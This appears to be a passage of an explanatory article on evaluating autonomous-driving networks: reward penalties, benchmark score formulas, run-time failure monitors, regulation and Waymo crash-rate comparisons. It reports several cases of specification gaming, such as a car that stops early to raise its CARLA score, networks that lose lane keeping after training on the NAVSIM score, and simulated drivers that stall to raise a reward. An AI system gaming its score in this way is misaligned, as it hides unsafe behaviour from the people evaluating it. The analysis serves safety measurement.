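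A network can still crash much less often than the break-even rate, since fewer crashes over the same distance always mean a higher score. The low penalty matters when the car has to give up progress to avoid a crash. Suppose training runs last a fixed time, and slowing down beside the parked van means the example car covers 50 m less and loses 0.05 points. With a penalty of 100, slowing down raises the car's average score only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 2,000. If a pedestrian steps out from behind one van in 5,000, the car scores more on average by passing at full speed. With a penalty of 800,000, a cut of more than 1 in 16 million is enough to make slowing down the better choice.

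An untrained network crashes constantly, so with a heavy penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a network that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value during training.

They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. These habits are not always safe. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian at the kerb. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the network drove well enough. A reward tuned this way may work only with the team's training method and simulator.

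### The CARLA driving score

Public benchmarks combine several failure conditions into one score. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.50 for each pedestrian hit. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, higher than the 45 given to a car that drives perfectly but stops safely after 45% of the route.

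Multiplying the penalties also made it worthwhile to give up early on long routes. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, approximated the expected score after a share *x* of the route as

100 × *x* × *I*^(*Lx*)

where *L* is the route length in kilometres and *I* is the average penalty factor per kilometre. The score is highest at *x* = −1/(*L* ln *I*). For their version of TransFuser++, *L* was about 10.3 and *I* about 0.43, so the best place to stop was after 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km.

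In practice, they made the car stop after about 1.5 km. Its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 although the network had not become any better at driving, and the share of the route the car completed fell from 69% to 11%.

The CARLA Leaderboard organisers changed the penalty formula in March 2025 because participants were looking for the best moment to stop. Under *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the sum of the coefficients for all violations. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

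| Violation | Original factor after one, then four | Current factor after one, then four |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50, then 0.06 | 0.50, then 0.20 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60, then 0.13 | 0.59, then 0.26 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65, then 0.18 | 0.63, then 0.29 |
| Running a red light | 0.70, then 0.24 | 0.71, then 0.38 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80, then 0.41 | 0.80, then 0.50 |

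A single violation lowers the score about as much as before, so the car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route still scores higher than the one that stops at 45%. Repeated violations now reduce the score less than they did. If violations occur at a steady rate, driving further now always raises the expected score.

Stopping early can still raise the expected score when the danger is concentrated in one part of the route. Suppose a car has completed 90% of a route without a violation and has an even chance of hitting a pedestrian in the last 10%. It scores 90 if it stops and 75 on average if it continues. Stopping might well be right on a real road, but only in a safe place, and the formula does not include where the car stops.

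### How other benchmarks combine failures

The planning benchmark nuPlan treats the worst failures as gates. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives its formula as

*C* × *D* × *W* × *M* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 4*S* + 2*K*)/16

The gates cover collisions (*C*), the drivable area (*D*), driving direction (*W*) and minimum progress (*M*). The weighted average covers progress (*P*), time to collision (*T*), the speed limit (*S*) and comfort (*K*). According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), *C* is 0 after an at-fault collision with a person or vehicle, and 0.5 after an at-fault collision with a single object.

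*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which a network plans four seconds of driving from real camera images. A program then simulates the plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is *C* × *D* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*K*)/12, where *C* is the score for avoiding collisions, *D* for staying in the drivable area, *P* for progress, *T* for time to collision and *K* for comfort. No minimum progress is required, so a car that starts stationary and never moves can get full marks for time to collision and comfort and score 7/12, or 58 out of 100.

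Bench2Drive uses 220 short CARLA routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. Besides the driving score, it reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car reaches the destination in time without a traffic violation. A car that stops early therefore fails the route. But as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out, the success rate does not depend on how severe a failure is, so running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

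The next table gives the highest score that each formula allows for a drive that is otherwise perfect.

| What the car does | CARLA 2.1 | Bench2Drive success | nuPlan | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian and is at fault | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits a bollard and is at fault | 63 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Drives off the road for 5% of the route | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

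A developer could change which of two networks looks safer just by switching benchmarks. Even on one benchmark, an average score doesn't show where a network is weak. In 2024, the TransFuser++ network that Zimmerlin and colleagues trained had a success rate of 67% on Bench2Drive, twice that of the next best network. It succeeded on 83% of the emergency braking routes but only 40% of those that required giving way.

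On NAVSIM, the human drivers in the recordings score 95, and a car that keeps its speed and direction constant scores 22. The best result in *When the Score Becomes the Target* is 94.9, for a system called TOAD. Since networks now score about as well as people, it is more useful to examine behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of NAVSIM, which adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights and includes lane keeping in the average. It also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. If the human entered the opposite lane to pass a parked van, the network can therefore do the same without anyone having to write an exception. But the waiver also applies if the human drifted over the line while distracted. A safer version would waive the penalty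 only if the recording also showed an obstacle.

The organisers have since corrected how the scoring program applies this waiver. *WA-JEPA* (2026) separately labels its corrected scores, which are not comparable with older ones.

### Training a network on the score

Many recent driving networks first learn to imitate human drivers and then go through reinforcement learning with a reward based on the NAVSIM score. A plan that causes a collision with a road user or leaves the drivable area gets zero reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* compares released networks before and after reinforcement learning. The four in the table build on vision-language models, which process images and text together. Lane keeping and direction are compliance scores out of 100, and the original NAVSIM score includes neither.

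| Network | NAVSIM score | Lane keeping | Driving direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 86.3, then 90.5 | 86.0, then 80.2 | 98.0, then 96.7 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 86.9, then 90.3 | 85.7, then 83.2 | 98.0, then 97.4 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9, then 90.5 | 86.3, then 85.1 | 98.7, then 98.5 |
| NoRD | 73.8, then 84.6 | 81.3, then 82.7 | 94.6, then 96.3 |

Three networks scored higher overall after the training but kept to their lanes less well. The change in direction for Qwen-Drive was too small to be statistically reliable. NoRD improved on every measure in the table, perhaps because it started from a much lower score and had more faults to correct. Training on an incomplete score can therefore make the omitted behaviour worse, though it doesn't always do so.

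To test the omission, the researchers also took 42 plans that followed the route and shifted each one sideways, so that the car drove against traffic for 8.8 m on average. Both versions of each plan avoided at-fault collisions and stayed in the drivable area. The average score changed by about 0.002 points out of 100.

A higher score can also depend on how the simulator turns a plan into movement. NAVSIM uses a simulated controller that follows the plan approximately and smooths out abrupt changes. The alternative, called playback, moves the car exactly through the planned positions. The researchers ran Qwen-Drive in 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second.

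| How the car follows the plan | Score before, then after reinforcement learning | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated controller | 70, then 83 | 66, then 27 |
| Playback | 79, then 40 | 26, then 111 |

The same training more than halved road departures with the controller but more than quadrupled them with playback. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the trained network's plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to raise the speed again before the car slowed. A real car follows plans through its own steering and brakes, so neither result shows how it would drive. Developers should repeat the comparison with a model of the controller they intend to use.

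Some teams train on preferences instead. *DriveDPO* (2025) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the network to make the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. This avoids choosing an exact penalty for each failure, but someone still has to define which of two plans is safer, and a gap in that definition can affect the network in a similar way.

A good safeguard is to measure some behaviour that is not used in training. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated drivers that raised their speed-related reward by stalling. The reward alone looked like a success, but the researchers noticed the problem because they also measured how many drivers had almost stopped moving.

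### Learning requirements from human drivers

Recordings of people driving contain violations as well as skill, so training a network to imitate human drivers may not avoid the difficulty of writing a reward. In the German motorway data that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, about 22% of vehicles exceeded the speed limit at some point. A network that copied those drivers perfectly would speed as often as they did, and a developer who measured only how much it differed from them would find no error.

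Removing violations from the training data requires defining a violation. A developer could check the recordings against formal traffic rules and discard each drive that breaks one, but some of those drives are worth keeping. If the developer discards every drive that crosses a solid line, the network may have no examples of getting past a badly parked van. The choice of what to discard acts as a specification, so the developer should write it down and test the network against it.

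A network can learn the wrong behaviour even from faultless demonstrations. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained TransFuser++ on drives by a rule-based program that knows where every pedestrian is. By default, the program slowed down early for pedestrians still hidden behind parked vehicles. The team changed it to brake later and harder, stopping about 4 m from the pedestrian, who was by then in clear view. Networks trained on the later braking hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the program's own collision rate stayed the same.

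The likely reason is that the network receives only sensor data. The images showed no cause for the early braking, whereas the late braking always coincided with a person in front of the car. A human driver would instead want the network to learn to slow down beside a parked van in case someone steps out. To teach that, the developer could have the program slow down for the van itself, which is visible to the network, whether or not anyone is behind it.

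A controller trained by imitation also has no written requirements that could help explain a failure. On some routes, TransFuser++ moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks and did not return. It planned to move back while the traffic cones were in the camera image, but once they had left the image it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, and it often hit oncoming traffic. Nobody had written the rule "return to your lane after passing an obstacle", so nobody could check it before the test. A tester can add such a rule, but only after thinking of it or seeing a failure.

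### Predicting failures during a drive

A run-time monitor checks the network while it drives and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely, so that the car can slow down or stop. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues introduced one called SelfOracle in 2020. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, then reconstructs it. The autoencoder trains only on images from normal driving, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, and a large reconstruction error sets off the alarm. In a simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead.

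ThirdEye, a monitor that Stocco and other colleagues presented in 2022, uses the driving network's attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the steering. It raises an alarm when a map looks unusual, and its best version predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead. In 2024, Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Stocco used the driving network's uncertainty for the same purpose.

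The length of the warning matters as much as the detection rate. At 72 km/h, the example car needs three seconds to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², so a warning of "up to" three seconds is just long enough at best. These monitors also respond to unusual input rather than to danger itself. They may raise an alarm at a strange building that the car would pass safely, and they may miss a pedestrian stepping out on a familiar street until it is too late to stop.

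A monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate both depend on what the evaluator labels as a failure. If a monitor raises an alarm in 60 out of 1,000 stretches of driving, those labels determine how many of the 60 alarms count as correct detections and how many as false alarms.

| Failure label | Stretches that end in failure | Failures with an alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
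| The whole car leaves the lane | 20 | 18 (90%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Any part of the car leaves the lane | 100 | 55 (55%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |

The monitor and its alarms are identical in both rows. Under the looser definition of failure in the top row, the monitor seems to catch nearly all failures but raise many false alarms. Under the stricter definition, its alarms seem reliable, but it misses almost half of the failures. Published detection rates are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same failure condition.

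The evaluator also has to decide how early an alarm may come. If only alarms in the last three seconds before a failure count, a correct warning six seconds ahead is scored as a false alarm. An alarm that makes the car brake and prevents a crash would also look false, because no failure follows. To score it fairly, the evaluator should repeat the run with the monitor disconnected to see whether the car crashes.

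Labels also affect what monitors learn to detect when they are trained on examples of failures. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, trained a collision detector on ten-second clips from CARLA. Each clip has a single label for whether it contains a collision. The collisions occur between 2.5 and 7.5 seconds into the clip, so most collision clips show the aftermath as well as the approach. A detector could label these clips correctly by recognising a crash that has already happened, so accuracy on whole clips does not show that it can warn of a crash beforehand.

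The team fed the detector's risk score into TransFuser++, using only past images, and briefly retrained the driving network. Compared with the original network, the driving score rose by 14% and the share of the route completed rose by 7%. These gains are better evidence of the detector's usefulness than its accuracy on clips, because they come from closed-loop driving.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of labelled failures. Of the 477 collision clips in the test set, only 29 show a pedestrian being hit. A detector that missed all 29 but caught the rest would still have a detection rate of 94%. Developers should therefore report the rate separately for pedestrians, vehicles and objects. A detector trained only on collisions also needs a separate test for leaving the road.

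### End-to-end systems in the UN rules

Japan's paper of 2 October 2026 raises concerns about end-to-end systems but also describes advantages. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they rely less on detailed maps.

Japan proposes three steps for deciding how the UN rules should treat end-to-end systems. Experts would first identify the main issues, then discuss them and consider whether these systems need their own requirements, and finally draft amendments based on their conclusions. Japan has not yet proposed any specific requirement or threshold.

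Later that month, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through company processes. Manufacturers would need a management system covering training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. This is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update. An audit could reveal which rewards and data a company used, but not how the resulting network drives. Waymo's school bus fault appeared after a software update, so even if regulators don't require a new approval for each update, they should still require companies to repeat the behaviour tests after each one.

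Japan's second step would be a good place to address training on the test. Japan could require manufacturers to disclose the rewards, scores and data filters they used, and assessors could then use different measures. For example, if a manufacturer had trained its network on collisions and time to collision, an assessor could check how fast the car passes a parked van when nobody steps out.

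## Deciding how many failures are acceptable

Any fleet that drives far enough will sometimes fail, so a list of failed runs is not enough to decide whether a vehicle should be allowed on the road. Someone also has to choose a limit on how often the vehicle may fail and collect enough evidence to tell whether it stays within that limit.

### Competing criteria

Regulators could set a maximum rate of deaths. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, gives an indicative limit in a footnote of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left this figure unchanged but added requirements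 for automated valet parking, in which the car drives at 30 km/h or less and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path.

A fixed limit gives engineers a target before they have any crash data, and it does not loosen if human drivers get worse. But when the limit is set per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile depends on speed. The EU figure allows 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles at an average of 30 mph, less than a third of the 2013 US rate of 1.09, and 0.67 at 15 mph. A strict limit could also keep out a car that would save lives. A car with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles at 30 mph would exceed the EU limit, even though its death rate would be less than half the 2013 US rate.

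The alternative is to compare the car with human drivers. The EU regulation also does this by defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that engineers use with ISO 21448. "Globally at least as good" means no worse than the existing system, and "positive risk balance" means that the benefits outweigh any new risks. "As low as reasonably practicable" is more demanding, since a car that is already safer than human drivers must still be made safer if the improvement is affordable.

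The argument for accepting any car that is safer than human drivers is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument works only if the cars are safer, and Koopman and Widen point out that a comparable human baseline is hard to find.

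An overall improvement can also leave some people worse off, for example if total deaths fall but more pedestrians die. A further criterion is therefore that driving becomes no more dangerous for any group or in any type of situation. Under a related rule in the EU regulation, an ADS must not treat the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of its occupants.

Evaluators can divide people and situations into any number of groups, and comparing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the ADS is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding it worse. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 40%. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups before they see the data.

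Others would rule out negligent behaviour however safe the vehicle is on average. A human driver with a spotless record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has historically looked for specific defects and patterns of losses rather than assessing whether a vehicle reduces risk on balance. Waymo's school bus recall fits this approach.

Taking a fleet off the road can also cause harm. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. Based on the crash rates Waymo publishes, human drivers covering the same distance would be involved in about 12 more injury crashes each week than its vehicles. Some passengers would take a bus instead, so the real difference would be smaller.

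It seems sensible to combine these criteria by requiring a lower overall rate than human drivers before wide release, and treating a worse result for one group, or a repeated negligent behaviour, as a defect the company must fix. If the fix takes time, the regulator can restrict the driving concerned, for example around schools at the start and end of the day, without stopping the whole fleet.

### How many miles are enough

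Suppose deaths occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this calculation to self-driving cars. To show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, it needs about 435 million miles, and if two occur, 578 million. Showing that a fleet meets the EU figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

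A safe car can easily miss this standard. One with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Failing to prove that a car is safer than people is therefore weak evidence that it is more dangerous.

Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. If human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving vehicle is no worse than human drivers on this measure. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, just as few near misses do not guarantee few crashes. The calculation also holds only if the software, roads and weather stay much the same.

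### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Developers cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release, so they test individual scenarios and estimate the overall failure rate. They multiply the share of runs that fail in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs on the road, then add up the results. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the reverse calculation, in which engineers divide an overall limit on failures into targets for each class of scenario.

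The next table compares two versions of the example car's software, using invented figures.

| Scenario | Occurrences per million km | Version A fails | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20 | 2% | 1% |
| Another car cuts in sharply | 400 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bend with worn lane markings | 5,000 | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Version A would have 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 failures per million km and version B would have 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.5, so version A is safer by this measure. But if the developer ran 1,000 tests of each scenario and simply counted failures, version A would have about 21 and version B about 13.

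A wrong weight can reverse the result too. If pedestrians actually step out 100 times per million km, version A has 2.5 failures and version B has 2.3. Version B is now the safer choice, although both versions behave the same as before in each scenario. Frequencies differ between a school street and an industrial estate, so a developer who moves the car to a new district has to measure them again. Any scenario missing from the list has a weight of zero, so failures in it don't count towards the total.

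The weights should also reflect severity, since a vehicle that fails at a bend may only end up on an empty verge. Confirming a low failure share also takes many tests. The developer would need about 150,000 runs without a failure to support the figure of 0.002% with 95% confidence.

Some rules set a minimum for each scenario instead. Under the EU regulation, an ADS on urban and rural roads must slow down by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who was hidden from view. The two controllers that hit the pedestrian beside the van had braked from 72 km/h to 10 and 40 km/h, so both would meet this minimum, though a weighted estimate of deaths would give them different scores.

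### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
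| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures have been stable. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% for serious injuries, 82% for injuries of any kind and 82% for airbag deployments in any vehicle.

The results can also help show whether any group is worse off. Waymo was in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 93 and 65 expected from the human benchmark. The improvement was proportionally smaller for front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. Waymo was in 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment compared with 13 expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

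The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, events off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand.

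Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, including uncertain cases, in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is strong supporting evidence because the researchers used a different method and built their own human benchmark. It is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also written guidance on such comparisons with Waymo researchers.

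The results do not extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable driverless crashes for Cruise but could not calculate a rate, because only Waymo published enough mileage data. They recommend that the government require every company to report its miles by month and location. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also have reservations because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

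### Choosing the human benchmark

The human benchmark has to use the same unit as the fleet's crash rate. Waymo counts how many of its vehicles are in crashes, so it counts human-driven vehicles in crashes too. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the lower figure would make its crash rate, relative to human drivers', look almost twice as high as it is.

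Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo and the IIHS researchers both exclude freeways from the human data, so neither comparison shows how the cars perform there. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and 2 times in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that drives 80% of its miles in the centre needs a benchmark of 5.2. If it crashed 2 times per million miles, its rate would be 29% below the unadjusted benchmark but 62% below the adjusted one.

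The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 for a wider area that includes Oakland. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% on Waymo's figures and 76% on theirs. Much of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from geography, though they also cover different years.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises their injury crash rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which drivers are more likely to report.

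Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving remain unadjusted for because nobody has suitable mileage data. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to cause milder injuries, which favours Waymo. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the comparison understates its advantage. About half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

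### One fleet, several crash rates

The IIHS data also show how much the definition of a crash affects the comparison with human drivers. The table applies four definitions to the same 50 million driverless miles and compares each result with the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| What counts as a Waymo crash | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
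|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the study sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Crashes a reasonable person would or might report to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| The 64 crashes, but only where Waymo was or may have been the main contributor | 10 | 0.20 | 95% lower |

The 68% figure is the best of the four because it comes closest to applying the same standard to Waymo and human drivers. The top row makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers, but it counts light scrapes only for Waymo. The bottom row makes the fleet look 20 times safer, but it leaves out crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes only from Waymo's total.

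Adding unreported human crashes would change the top row again. Waymo's website gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Using those figures, and 32% for injury crashes, the human rate becomes about 8.6 or 10.7 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 7.45 is then 14% or 30% lower. The human rate for minor crashes is too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

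Waymo's reported safety advantage also depends on which crashes are counted. Over its first 22 million driverless miles, Waymo (2024) reported 84% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers, 73% fewer with injuries and 48% fewer recorded by police. A company could look safer by publishing only the airbag figure, so evaluators should choose the outcome in advance or publish results for all of them.

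Counting crashes regardless of fault includes some that the ADS could hardly have prevented. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Under Waymo's rules, the crash counts towards its serious-injury rate if the police rate the woman's injuries as incapacitating. The human benchmark also includes crashes that the driver could hardly have prevented.

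Reporting rules can also change partway through a data series. NHTSA's order originally covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 it has set a damage threshold for minor crashes. That change alone could reduce the number of reports per mile.

### Software changes

Waymo's totals combine every software release since driverless service began. The added mileage makes the rates more precise, but it can hide a fault in the newest release. The second quarter of 2026 makes up about 19% of the total distance, so if the injury rate had doubled in that quarter, the combined rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles, still 79% below the human benchmark.

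Monthly figures would be more informative. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month and would normally be in about 11 injury crashes. A doubling to 22 would probably stand out. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to track this way. They happen about once every five months, so a release could double their number without anyone noticing for a long time. Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case, not these crash rates, to decide whether a new release is ready. Regulators should still ask for the rates by release to check whether those decisions were right.

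### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its simulations offer some indirect evidence. When it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they included only crashes that humans had caused, so they could not reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that the software might make.

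The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in its 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national figure of 1.09 partly because one death can involve several vehicles. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one in three chance of none, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence that the driverless vehicles were safer than human drivers.

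The data are more informative at 271.3 million miles, over which the same rate predicts about six fatal crashes. This figure is rough because Waymo's cars drive mostly on slower streets. Waymo's published reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse implies three such crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. That category includes deaths, so at most three of the counted crashes were fatal. The count might be missing some cases, because Waymo leaves a crash unclassified until it obtains the police report.

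A death rate as high as the human one would be very unlikely if none of the three was fatal, but still plausible if all three were, because a fleet with six expected fatal crashes has three or fewer about 15% of the time. Even one crash can therefore matter, and it may have little to do with the software. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Waymo's published comparison does not yet cover Dallas, but once it does, a count of fatal crashes regardless of fault would have to include this one.
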